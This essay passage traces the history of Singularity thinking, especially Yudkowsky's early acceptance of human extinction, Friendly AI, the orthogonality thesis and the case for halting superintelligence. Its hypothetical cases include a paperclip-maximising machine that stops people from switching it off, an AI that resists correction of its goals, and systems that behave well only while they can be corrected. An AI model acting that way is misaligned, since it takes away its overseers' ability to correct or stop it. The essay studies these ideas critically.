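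People already accept something like this. A woman of forty remembers little of being four and no longer wants the same things, yet nobody thinks the child has died. Adults usually feel affection for the children they were, and Vinge doubted that a vastly larger mind would feel this for the person it had been. But affection does not keep a past self alive, so its absence does not show that anyone has died. That lack of affection would matter more to the people who had stayed human, because a being with no fellow-feeling for the person it used to be may not have much for them.

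A person who grows this slowly lives through every stage, chooses each change, and can stop if she dislikes where it is leading, none of which Moravec's successors could give her. But if stopping means falling behind beings that will then take what she needs to live, she loses that advantage and has to keep changing whether or not she likes the result.

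## Why did Eliezer Yudkowsky accept human extinction as a possible price?

Yudkowsky hoped the Singularity would upgrade everyone, but from 1996 to 2000 he argued that superintelligence was the right goal whatever happened to people, because a much wiser mind would know what was worth doing and would do it. He first made this argument on the Extropians list at seventeen, and he later rejected it.

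### The Interim Meaning of Life

When Yudkowsky announced his web pages on 18 November 1996, the Interim Meaning of Life was only a slogan about speed. He explained the reasoning behind it on 3 December, in a thread titled "Singularity-worship".

People do most things for the sake of something else. Yudkowsky's example was crossing a room to get a tissue, in order to blow one's nose and stop an itch. The walk is pointless if a tissue is already within reach, so it is useful for a mind to check what its goals are for. Most chains of human goals end in something that evolution or upbringing put there and nobody has justified. Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that would justify itself without another goal behind it, much as a First Cause would need no earlier cause.

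He did not know what this goal was, but he thought that any mind that questioned all its goals would start looking for it, and that a smarter mind would have more success. He concluded that, until it was found, the sensible aim was to build such a mind, and he restated the Interim Meaning as "Find the Meaning via Singularity".

Yudkowsky reasoned that if human lives have an objective meaning, the Powers will know it. If they have none, he wrote, "I - ethically speaking - don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms." He believed that human lives did have meaning and concluded that the Powers "won't knock us off".

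Yudkowsky had been just as confident the day before, when he divided problems into those that people must solve before the Singularity and those that could wait until afterwards. He thought that whether the Singularity was a good thing and whether the Powers would be ethical could both wait. People needed only rough answers for the time being, and his were "Almost certainly" and "of course". Later that evening, he traced the worry that Powers would consider humans insignificant to an evolved fear of being replaced. But an evolved fear can still be accurate, as the fear of snakes is. He also admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers that ethics did not bind. Whether a Power obeyed the Meaning after finding it would depend partly on how far the Power could redesign itself.

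Damien Sullivan objected at once. He wrote that his own life was almost infinitely valuable to him and that the arrival of Powers would not change that, "but what's their value of my life?" On 9 December he answered the sentence about spare atoms with "I care." He also pointed out that Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning was, yet assumed that a Power that found it would be ethical.

### From confidence to acceptance

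By 1998 Yudkowsky had conceded much of this. He admitted in *Singularity Analysis* that when he called the Powers ethical, he had had no idea what "ethical" meant, and had not realised that the ultimate good might involve breaking humanity up for its atoms. He now thought that our fate depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value us, we would die. If they valued us but would not force us, we might live in a simulated world until we chose to grow up. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said they changed every month.

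Yudkowsky (1998) gave the most personal statement of his new position in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* on 7 September, at the start of the two-week debate that Hanson had organised. He recalled that he had once wanted to upload himself and walk through his favourite fantasy worlds. Reading Vinge had given him a larger dream, but one still "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", because he had assumed that ethical Powers would let him survive and become one of them. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart, since simple efficiency might require it. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race as his only reward.

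Yudkowsky favored pursuing the Singularity even though it might lead to human extinction. He argued that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years. Some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so he saw no point in putting the choice off. He also thought it might not be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater".

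Yudkowsky was right to be suspicious of a theory that promised him everything he wanted, because hope can distort an estimate of what will happen. But he was wrong to also treat his wish to survive as a kind of error. A woman waiting for medical test results should try not to let hope affect her estimate of the odds, but she has no reason to stop wanting to be well.

Another problem with the argument from eventual death is that a doctor could use it to justify not treating patients. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, its extinction now would prevent 40 million generations, at 25 years each, from ever living.

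### Right in every case?

Yudkowsky said in the same post that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent. This makes sense if he was relying on a dominance argument, which claims that one option is at least as good as the others in every possible case and better in some. The choice then doesn't depend on how likely each case is.

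| | Build a superintelligence | Do not build one |
|---|---|---|
| Life has an objective meaning | It finds the meaning and acts on it | People may never find it |
| Life has no objective meaning | Nothing is lost | Nothing is gained |

The same argument can be put in terms of expected value. Let *p* be the probability that life has an objective meaning, and let *V* measure how well a choice serves that meaning. The value of the choice is then

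*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0

If life is meaningless, every choice is worth zero, so the choice with the highest value if life has meaning (*V*) wins whether the probability of meaning (*p*) is 90 per cent or 1 per cent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out" when he decides how to spend his effort. The arithmetic is correct. The problems are the assumptions that every choice is worth zero if life is meaningless and that building a superintelligence has a high *V*.

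Assigning zero value to the case where nothing has objective meaning requires that people's wishes count for nothing unless something objective backs them up. Yudkowsky did not keep to this himself. On 4 December 1998, replying to a subscriber named Alejandro Dubrovsky, Yudkowsky (1998) defended his premise of moral realism, the view that moral questions have real answers independent of anyone's opinion. He argued that if moral realism was false, he could do whatever he wanted without being wrong, and he wanted to behave as if it was true. He therefore relied on his own wishes in the case where wishes were supposed to count for nothing. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to stay alive can act on that wish without being wrong.

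Two days earlier, Yudkowsky (1998) had told another subscriber, Paul Hughes, that if there were no real answers, "then mine are as good as anyone's." They would also be no better, and six billion other people would have to live or die by them. When Hughes said he would choose survival over logic every time, Yudkowsky replied that this was just embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". Hughes (1998) granted that his goal was perhaps arbitrary, then turned to Yudkowsky's own "supergoal". The desire to find the meaning of life also comes from an evolved brain, so if that origin discredits the desire to live, it also discredits this one.

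If wishes count, the probabilities matter again. Let *p* be the probability that life has an objective meaning, and suppose that the superintelligence would kill everyone. Building it would produce a net gain of *G* if life has an objective meaning and a loss of *L* if it doesn't, so building it is worthwhile only if *p* × *G* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *L*. When *p* is 10 per cent, *G* has to be more than nine times *L*.

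By the time he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* in April 2001, Yudkowsky no longer assumed that nothing would have value if morality had no objective form. He wrote that in that case, the meaning he would currently choose was Apotheosis, his name for endless growth for every human being. This implies that there would be something to lose even without objective morality.

The top row of the table assumes that a mind that discovers what is good will want to do it. Yudkowsky's best argument for this, in *Singularity Analysis*, was that truths survive repeated self-improvement better than lies do. He argued that a mind that keeps rewriting itself will keep asking why it has its goals. It will find no good reason for goals that someone merely installed, so those goals should eventually disappear and not return. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this becomes certain at some level of intelligence,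 at least for AIs that humans could design. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would keep arbitrary goals that people had programmed into them.

The tissue example shows the flaw in this argument. The mind gives up walking across the room because the walk no longer serves a further goal. A final goal doesn't serve a further goal, so the same check cannot remove it. A stamp collector may realize that stamps have no objective value and still keep collecting them.

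In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, Nick Bostrom objected that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and said he did not see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. Dan Fabulich (1998) doubted that a superintelligence could step outside every system of values and pick the real answer: "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent." The next day Bostrom (1998) wrote that he thought a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and how they intend to apply it, but that its builders would still have to give it a moral system, which Yudkowsky had called "exactly the wrong answer".

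In a January 1999 mailing-list message that appears to be his, Yudkowsky described objective morality as an unknown object that roughly matches our goals and "motivates superintelligences". This makes the link between intelligence and motivation true by definition, but leaves open whether anything fits the definition.

The table therefore needs another row, for a world in which life has an objective meaning and the machine ignores it. In that world, building the machine could kill everyone and serve no higher purpose. Yudkowsky knew this was possible. He told Bostrom that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. Building the machine is a poor way to test the assumption that made it seem safe, because the test could kill everyone.

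Hal Finney couldn't see what an objective morality would be. He described a moral system as a procedure for ranking possible actions, and asked how anyone could single out the right one from infinitely many. When asked whether an objective morality existed, Yudkowsky said the only honest answer was "I don't know". He compared morality to reality, saying that nobody can explain why anything exists, yet some opinions about the world are still correct.

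Bostrom disputed a different premise, that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Almost all reasonable people agree that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Bostrom (1998) did not claim that there are objective moral truths, but he thought that if there are any, we could be fairly confident that this is one. People might then also know that it is good for those now alive to survive the Singularity, and this knowledge should affect when and how hard they push for it.

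Yudkowsky would say only that torture was, with at least 90 per cent probability, not right, though he added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He thought that if human survival really mattered, superintelligences would see that, so people could leave the matter to them. This is a good answer for someone who already believes that superintelligences will act on moral truth, but Bostrom did not believe that. Yudkowsky also feared that human morality might be wrong in the way that belief in a flat Earth is wrong. People corrected that belief by measuring shadows and sailing round the world, but he could not name an observation that would correct a moral belief and could only hope that a superintelligence would make one.

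Dubrovsky wondered why the discovery should be good news. Yudkowsky replied that it would be "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out whether life was good or bad and act accordingly. That might mean ending life if the superintelligence found that it was bad.

### Dying for something better

Yudkowsky was more certain of the Singularity's value than of humanity's. In December 1998, he put the probability that the Singularity was a good thing at 98 per cent and the probability that human awareness was a good thing at 40 per cent, assuming that meaning exists at all. He gave no calculation for either figure. He thought human awareness was more likely than not to fall short of being a good thing, so he was not simply assuming a happy ending.

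Yudkowsky objected when people thought he was recommending extermination. He said he had never proposed to kill anyone, only to accept a superintelligence's judgement even if he knew that it would lead to our deaths. He argued that humans had such a dismal record of deciding that ends justify means that only a superintelligence should make such decisions. He treated the Cro-Magnons' extermination of the Neanderthals as historical fact, and said he could not decide whether he would have prevented it if he could have gone back in time. He would also have been content for people to grow into Powers slowly.

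This is different from wanting people dead, but the builder is still responsible. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he would not be responsible for the actions of an ethical superintelligence even if he had created it and correctly predicted what it would do. We do not usually excuse people on these grounds. Someone who sends for a judge, knowing that the judge will order a hanging, has helped cause the hanging. Yudkowsky could answer that no one is to blame if the judge is always right, but that assumes the superintelligence he built would be ethical, which he had no way to check in advance.

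Paul Hughes replied more simply that he would not give up his life so that a greater intelligence could evolve, just as he would not expect a mentally disabled child to die so that he could evolve.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky used the name "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction and renewal, for the extreme case in which superintelligence exterminates humanity. He thought that even if people knew any superintelligence would do this, everyone might still unite behind creating one. He considered dying while bringing a better being into existence much less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He called the Shiva-Singularity far less attractive than Apotheosis, but thought that facing the possibility openly made it less frightening.

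His comparison treats humanity like one old person with little time left. When people die of old age, their children and friends usually outlive them, along with most of what they cared about. In a Shiva-Singularity, none of that survives unless the machine chooses to keep it. The idea also depends on the machine being better, so it fails if there is no objective meaning or if the machine ignores it.

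Yudkowsky also did not really expect everyone to share the goal. Three months before the exchange with Bostrom, he argued that attempts to control the Singularity would end with the Earth scoured bare before a superintelligence finally emerged. He said he might find even this acceptable, but "I don't think anyone else would".

Yudkowsky hoped for a much more conventional outcome. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he wanted to serve the ultimate good and hoped it would turn out to be Apotheosis. But he would not make his support depend on that hope. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". When Hughes asked which of these he would prefer, he said that it made no difference to him, because what mattered was that the intelligence should exist.

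### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought humanity would destroy itself if the Singularity took too long. The aim of having a superintelligence discover the meaning of life gave him no reason to rush, since it could do so in a hundred years' time. He told Bostrom that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so, and that a sense of urgency was probably "a human perversion".

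Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a short global war. He reasoned that as technology improves, destroying the world takes fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology can do it. A small group might try to prevent this by seizing control first, but a group small enough to contain no cheats would have too few researchers to do the work. He therefore saw only two lasting outcomes, destruction or a Singularity. Someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and the superintelligence might at least have a conscience. In December 1999 he described the purpose of AI as including "ending human history before it gets ugly".

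A person who cares only about staying alive could accept this argument, because it requires no theory of objective meaning. But it requires comparing the risk of war with the risk from superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought the war almost inevitable, but he had also said he had no idea whether superintelligences would spare us. Without some estimate of that risk, he could not show that hurrying would make people more likely to survive. He could say that death by superintelligence was better than death in the war, but he would then be relying on the Shiva-Singularity again.

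He also concluded too quickly that because the world was unstable, it would soon collapse. Some unstable things fall immediately, like a pencil balanced on its point, but others can last a long time, as a boulder on a ledge may stay there for ten thousand years. Nobody has yet built the weapons he feared, although this does not prove the danger was small when he wrote.

A subscriber who signed himself den Otter asked why AI had to come first, and proposed making superintelligences out of people through implants and gradual uploading. Yudkowsky answered that this was too slow, since each round of enhancement would take at least ten years and have to begin in infancy. He also trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs, and expected the first enhanced humans to build an AI anyway.

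den Otter replied that people should weigh the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra years against the chance that an AI would end their existence. He thought that moving into space would make waiting safer still. The main question was what was safer, he wrote, and not what was easier. This was the right comparison to make, though neither man put numbers on it.

### The cost of waiting

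Yudkowsky's other practical argument, in the *Principles*, was that delay would condemn many people then living to die of old age. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to still be alive at Apotheosis.

Whether that justifies haste depends on how much the haste adds to the risk of extinction. Suppose that:

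- a good Singularity ends death immediately, and a bad one kills everyone;
- the world has 6.1 billion people, as it did in 2000;
- each living person counts equally, and future generations don't count at all.

Reaching superintelligence a year sooner then saves at most 55 million lives. Each additional percentage point of extinction risk adds 61 million deaths on average, so the gain disappears if hurrying raises the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. A year of extra care that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 would save more people than the delay would kill. For ten years of haste, the gain disappears at about nine percentage points.

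Most changes to the assumptions weaken the case for haste. If the chance of a bad Singularity is already 50 per cent, arriving a year early saves only half as many people on average, so an extra risk of about 0.45 percentage points cancels the benefit. If we also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, and they number ten times the present population, an extra risk of less than 0.1 percentage points cancels it.

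The risk of a nanotechnology war, by contrast, favours building superintelligence sooner. Suppose that waiting ten years for den Otter's enhanced humans would make superintelligence completely safe, but that each year brings a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone. Waiting then carries about an 18 per cent risk of extinction, and another 9 per cent of the people alive at the start die of ordinary causes. Waiting still saves more of them if an AI built today would have more than about a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. If the yearly chance of war is 5 per cent, the AI would have to be almost twice as likely to kill everyone before waiting was better. Den Otter and Yudkowsky could therefore both have been reasonable while disagreeing about how close the war was.

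Bostrom had put the simplest version of this choice to Yudkowsky in 1998. Bostrom felt sure that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by one year if that would dramatically increase everyone's chance of survival. Yudkowsky replied that his answer would depend on how the delay affected the chance of a Singularity. He would have waited to make the Singularity more certain, but he would not say that he would wait to save everyone's lives.

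That answer is hard to reconcile with his concern about 150,000 deaths a day. Killing everyone alive in 2000 would have caused as many deaths as occur in 111 years at that rate, and his grandparents would have been among the dead.

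## Why did Singularity advocates turn from speed to safety?

In June 2001, two and a half years after Yudkowsky declined to put human survival ahead of the Singularity, his institute published his plan for an AI that would protect people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances beyond them.

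Yudkowsky later traced the change to a small doubt. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (dated 23 September 2008 on GreaterWrong), he recalled that in 2000 he still thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. He then realized that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. His argument allowed him to ignore their wish, but that would give them a reason to back a rival project that respected it, and the conflict might interfere with the right outcome if life did have meaning. He also thought that Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would probably prefer not to die.

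Sullivan had made much the same point in 1996 with the words "I care." That point affected Yudkowsky's plans only when he saw other people's wish to live as an obstacle to the project.

### What Friendly AI assumed about moral truth

Friendly AI began as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", as Yudkowsky put it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of the 2008 posts. Because he had a backup, he could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20 per cent chance, without feeling that the whole project was lost.

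By 2001, Yudkowsky regarded objective morality as "simply being one of the possibilities", after relying on it entirely for a year or two. He wanted an AI that would adopt an objective morality if it discovered one. If none existed, the AI would work from the reasons people give for their moral views, after removing factual mistakes and self-serving excuses. He expected those reasons to lead back to something nearly all humans share, so that two AIs taught by different people would end up closer to each other than their teachers were.

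He still assumed a great deal, though less than in 1998. Two people can agree on every fact about euthanasia and still disagree about whether to allow it, and he had no way to test whether such a disagreement disappears at a deeper level.

The most original part of the design was that the AI would treat "Friendliness" as something real that it knew only approximately, and its programmers' remarks as evidence about it. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is friendly. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers rarely make mistakes and are more likely to comment on a bad action than a good one.

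| What the programmers say | Probability that the action is friendly |
|---|---|
| "It is friendly" | 99.86% |
| Nothing | 95.24% |
| "It is unfriendly" | 0.1% |

An AI that reasons this way has a motive to ask questions and accept corrections, because they help it find out what it is trying to achieve. An AI whose goal is defined as whatever its current code describes would resist correction, because a new goal would make it worse at achieving the old one. The scheme's weakness, which Yudkowsky recognised, is that the AI's trust in the programmers also comes from the programmers. If the AI has an independent reason to distrust them, their assurances will not remove that distrust.

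He still valued speed. In 2001 he dropped his 1999 plan for an open-source "Manhattan Project" to build AI, but the institute intended to start programming as soon as it had the money. Even in 2002 he thought his 1997 plan might have worked.

### An engine that can steer anywhere

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had been misled by assuming that a logic able to compel any mind to act was the same as what humans mean by "right". Such a logic may not exist, and if it did, it might compel every mind to do something terrible. He also rejected the excuse that time was short: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." This rules out the Interim Meaning of Life, the argument that people should build one because their understanding was interim.

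The final break came while Yudkowsky was trying to write a science-fiction story. As he explained in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), the plot involved a device that forced certain outcomes without thinking about them. He already knew of two processes that produce very improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and the device gave him a third. He concluded that all three were "optimization processes", which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

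A thermostat steers the future weakly. It keeps a house near one of the many temperatures it could have, whether or not that temperature is worth having. A superintelligence would steer using a detailed model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of those outcomes. Improving the model does not change the ranking. Yudkowsky realised that whoever supplied the ranking would get a machine that could steer the future anywhere.

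He then saw that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a machine that was still looking for its goal could go on preparing forever.

This account is a memoir, and Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and could not bear to reread his old work. One reader remembered most of the events happening about a year earlier. But documents from the time support the outline. In 2001 Yudkowsky still gave objective morality a place in his AI design. By May 2004, he thought it more accurate to call his proposed AI a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" (Yudkowsky, 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). He dismisses his work up to 2002 as obsolete, including *Creating Friendly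 AI*.

Bostrom named this general principle the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a chess program searches for the moves most likely to win. With a small change to its code, it would search just as skilfully for the moves most likely to lose.

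The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might know them all and have no wish to act on them, a possibility that Yudkowsky's 1998 argument had left out. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, so it isn't enough to predict what a particular superintelligence will want.

Yudkowsky has not entirely ruled out his old view. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he listed conceivable worlds in which his institute's work had never been necessary. In one of them, "moral internalism" is true, meaning that any mind that recognises a moral truth is moved to act on it. But in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he had already called it a mistake to rely on a moral principle that any AI would inevitably discover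 for itself.

Some philosophers still defend a version of that hope. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) argued that human-friendly goals are too complicated to program in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn them and reason about what its goals should be. The paper also argued that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning might become ethical without anyone designing it to be. This could apply to a machine with a complicated, unfinished goal, but a machine with a simple goal has nothing left to work out. Seeing that other beings have goals much like its own would not by itself make it care about theirs.

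### A million paperclips

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. He later discussed a version with a limited goal, which is more instructive because it sounds harmless. Suppose engineers who want a million paperclips build a machine that scores one point if at least a million exist and zero otherwise, and that always picks the plan with the highest expected score.

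1. The machine runs an ordinary factory until it has made a million clips.
2. It counts them. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it miscounted, so its expected score is 0.999.
3. A second, independent count would raise the score to 0.999999. The gain is tiny, but nothing else earns points, so no cost can outweigh it.
4. It makes spare clips, builds better counting machines and protects the stock against rust and theft. All of this takes metal and energy, and each precaution raises the score slightly.
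5. People might switch it off or melt down the clips. If it can stop them safely, doing so also raises the score.

Greater intelligence makes all these steps easier but never gives the machine a reason to stop. The machine may predict exactly how horrified its builders would be, because such predictions are useful, but their horror doesn't affect its score. If the engineers told it to accept 99.9 per cent, it could stop after the first count, but nothing would make it prefer that to a much more destructive plan that also reached 99.9 per cent.

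In 2001 Yudkowsky had considered a similar case as a sceptic's objection to Friendly AI. An AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, turns the Solar System into computers and exterminates humanity. He answered that everyone who hears the story immediately recognises this as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement would too. But an AI could know that an act is unfriendly and still do it, as the paperclip machine shows. Yudkowsky partly saw this, since he thought the distinctive problem was building an AI that *wanted* to learn Friendliness.

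Yudkowsky had a similar dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then to promote it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. In a reply quoted in *Magical Categories* (2008), Hibbard said that the machine would recognise happiness more accurately than a human and would certainly not be "fooled" by tiny pictures. A superintelligence could indeed tell a picture from a person, but it could still prefer the pictures if training had rewarded some feature that both share, since it could make far more of them.

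A reader called Roko raised a better objection under the 2008 post on optimization. He wrote that human minds don't maximise a single score, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves come to do so. He added that people shouldn't build a design just because it is simple to describe mathematically. Another reader replied that even a program that endlessly alternates between two outputs can be described as maximising alternation. Roko answered that such a loose definition makes every agent trivially a maximiser, so calling an agent one doesn't help predict what it will do. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers but thought the insight stood. The paperclip machine proves that great intelligence can serve a worthless goal, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI systems people train will pursue one goal so single-mindedly.

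### When nearly right is not enough

Even if engineers avoided trivial goals, they might get human values slightly wrong. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and then repeat it until the stars burned out. He granted that some omissions would do less damage, but thought several would each be enough to ruin everything.

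He was claiming, in effect, that values multiply rather than add. A future could be scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten values. If it scored 1 on nine of them and 0 on the last, the average would be 0.9 but the product would be 0.

Boredom is a convincing case, but it does not show how many other values behave this way. Machines may also be able to learn complicated things closely enough. Nobody can write down what makes a picture look like a human face, yet image generators trained on photographs produce faces that most people cannot tell from real ones. But a powerful optimizer goes beyond imitating examples and searches for whatever scores highest, and the highest scores may come from cases where the measure is wrong. A computer that searches for the image a face detector rates most highly can end up with a pattern that no human would call a face.

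### How Bostrom got there

Bostrom had never believed that intelligence guaranteed goodness, so he had less to retract. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed badly programmed superintelligence with nuclear war and engineered disease among the sudden disasters he called "bangs". He imagined a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the Solar System into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it misguided to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He recommended holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy he called "differential technological development", in which the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the date.

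At first, he still wanted AI built quickly. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the paper with the paperclip example, he concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. He reasoned that humanity would have to survive both advanced nanotechnology and superintelligence, and that superintelligence could help with nanotechnology if it came first.

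Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 90 per cent. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above 19 per cent, waiting would be better. Bostrom's advice therefore depends on whether people can be both quick and careful.

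He published a stronger argument for caution in the same year. In *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that protecting humanity's future matters far more than settling space quickly, even though he calculated that every second's delay wastes enough energy to support an enormous number of lives. The stars will last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth one per cent of that, or ten million years of delay. By this reckoning, arriving a year sooner is not worth even a millionth of a percentage point of extra risk.

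This removes most of the case for speed, but only for people who value future lives as highly as present ones. For anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, Yudkowsky's wish for his four grandparents to live to see the Singularity would still be a reason to hurry.

### What they kept

Yudkowsky still expected a rapid takeoff and an event on the scale of the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. He argued about the speed at length with Robin Hanson in late 2008, and a later collection by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala includes both that exchange and a live debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2011. Yudkowsky told Horgan that the evidence favoured a cascade of self-improvements over a fizzle, since progress in chess programs had not slowed when they passed the human level and humans did not need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees. These examples suggest that abilities far above the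 human level are possible, but they don't show that an AI could reach them by rewriting itself, because human engineers improved the chess programs and natural selection improved the brains.

He still expected AI to improve rapidly, but he now treated this as a reason for safety rather than speed. In 2001 he compared a careful forecaster with a careful engineer, using a toll bridge as his example. A cautious forecast of revenue assumes that half the expected number of drivers will come, while a cautious engineering plan assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. For Friendly AI, he argued, the cautious assumption was that the machine would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours. That would leave no chance to correct a mistake, so the faster he expected the change to be, the more its builders had to get right beforehand.

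The hope for a posthuman future survived too. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he pictured it setting up a world with better rules and then fading into the background. He told Horgan that he did not want to be a cyborg but did want, at least in the abstract, to live as long as the physical universe would allow.

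He and his colleagues still meant to build the machine. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute was now called. One speaker expected to learn some important things only "from trying to build the systems".

### From building it first to not building it

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

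The book's argument depends on the two ideas that ended his early optimism and on a claim about how companies now make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because it contained energy. Their descendants then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. In 2001 Yudkowsky worried about which goal to give an AI and how to let it correct his mistakes. He now thinks nobody knows how to reliably give an AI any chosen goal.

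This is the most important premise in the book and the easiest to dispute. Many AI researchers think that training, testing and correction will improve as the systems do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system's good behaviour while people can still correct it is poor evidence of what it will do when they can't. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the result would nearly always be fatal.

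Other critics think the reversal left Yudkowsky's original ambition in place. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that people who fear advanced AI and people racing to build it largely share a vision of a posthuman utopia. Hanson had objected in 2008 that Yudkowsky's plan amounted to total war on the rest of humanity, a description Yudkowsky called unfair and inaccurate. But in 2001 Yudkowsky had expected the first self-improving AI to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He trusted a Friendly AI not to abuse that power, but a small group of programmers would have had to build it correctly.

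These critics are right about the ambition, but hoping for a good posthuman future does not mean accepting whatever replaces humanity. In 1998 Yudkowsky was prepared to let a superintelligence kill everyone if it judged that to be right. By 2001 he thought it was wrong even for a superintelligence to kill someone who wanted to live, and he imagined one that could not harm or alter anyone without their permission.

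They do not rule out a future in which everyone eventually chooses to stop being human. Yudkowsky's call for a halt is also a judgement about present methods, and he could withdraw it if someone found a safe one. People who want humanity to remain as it is can therefore agree with him about what to do now while wanting a different future.

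## Could it be stopped, and who had the right to decide?

Vinge and Yudkowsky once thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be useless or even harmful, because if we didn't build it, someone else would. People still make this argument, though Yudkowsky now wants an international halt.

### Why a ban might fail

The strongest statement of the argument that superintelligence could not be stopped is Vinge's, from 1993: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." If one company automates a factory and cuts its prices, its rivals have to automate too or lose their customers. Armies face the same pressure. Vinge thought the advantages of automation, "economic, military, even artistic", were so great that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He expected competition to defeat milder rules too, because any rules strict enough to make a superhuman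 machine safe would also make it less capable, and people would prefer the dangerous version.

Yudkowsky made it a rule not to suppress technologies, which he called Nonsuppression. He opposed banning or even regulating nanotechnology, although he expected it to cause a catastrophic war. He thought a ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He also saw a prisoner's dilemma among technologists, some of whom feared AI and loved nanotechnology while others felt the reverse. Each group could gain by suppressing the other's work, but if both tried, people with less foresight would end up in charge. He worried that public fear would spread from one technology to the next. He also did not trust himself to know which technologies the future would need, and he compared suppressing them to trying to "steer a car by shooting out the tires".

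These reasons don't fit together very well. If technologists can escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing not to attack one another's work, then people can sometimes agree on restraint, which contradicts the argument about rogue states. Humility about what a technology will do is also a reason to hesitate before building it, not just before banning it.

Yudkowsky favoured stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, as with nuclear weapons, but he called it suicide to suppress their development. That distinction makes much less sense for a superintelligence that might kill everyone than it does for bombs. The world survived the first bomb and could then try to limit the rest, but the first superintelligence might leave no time to do the same.

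### Bill Joy's alternative

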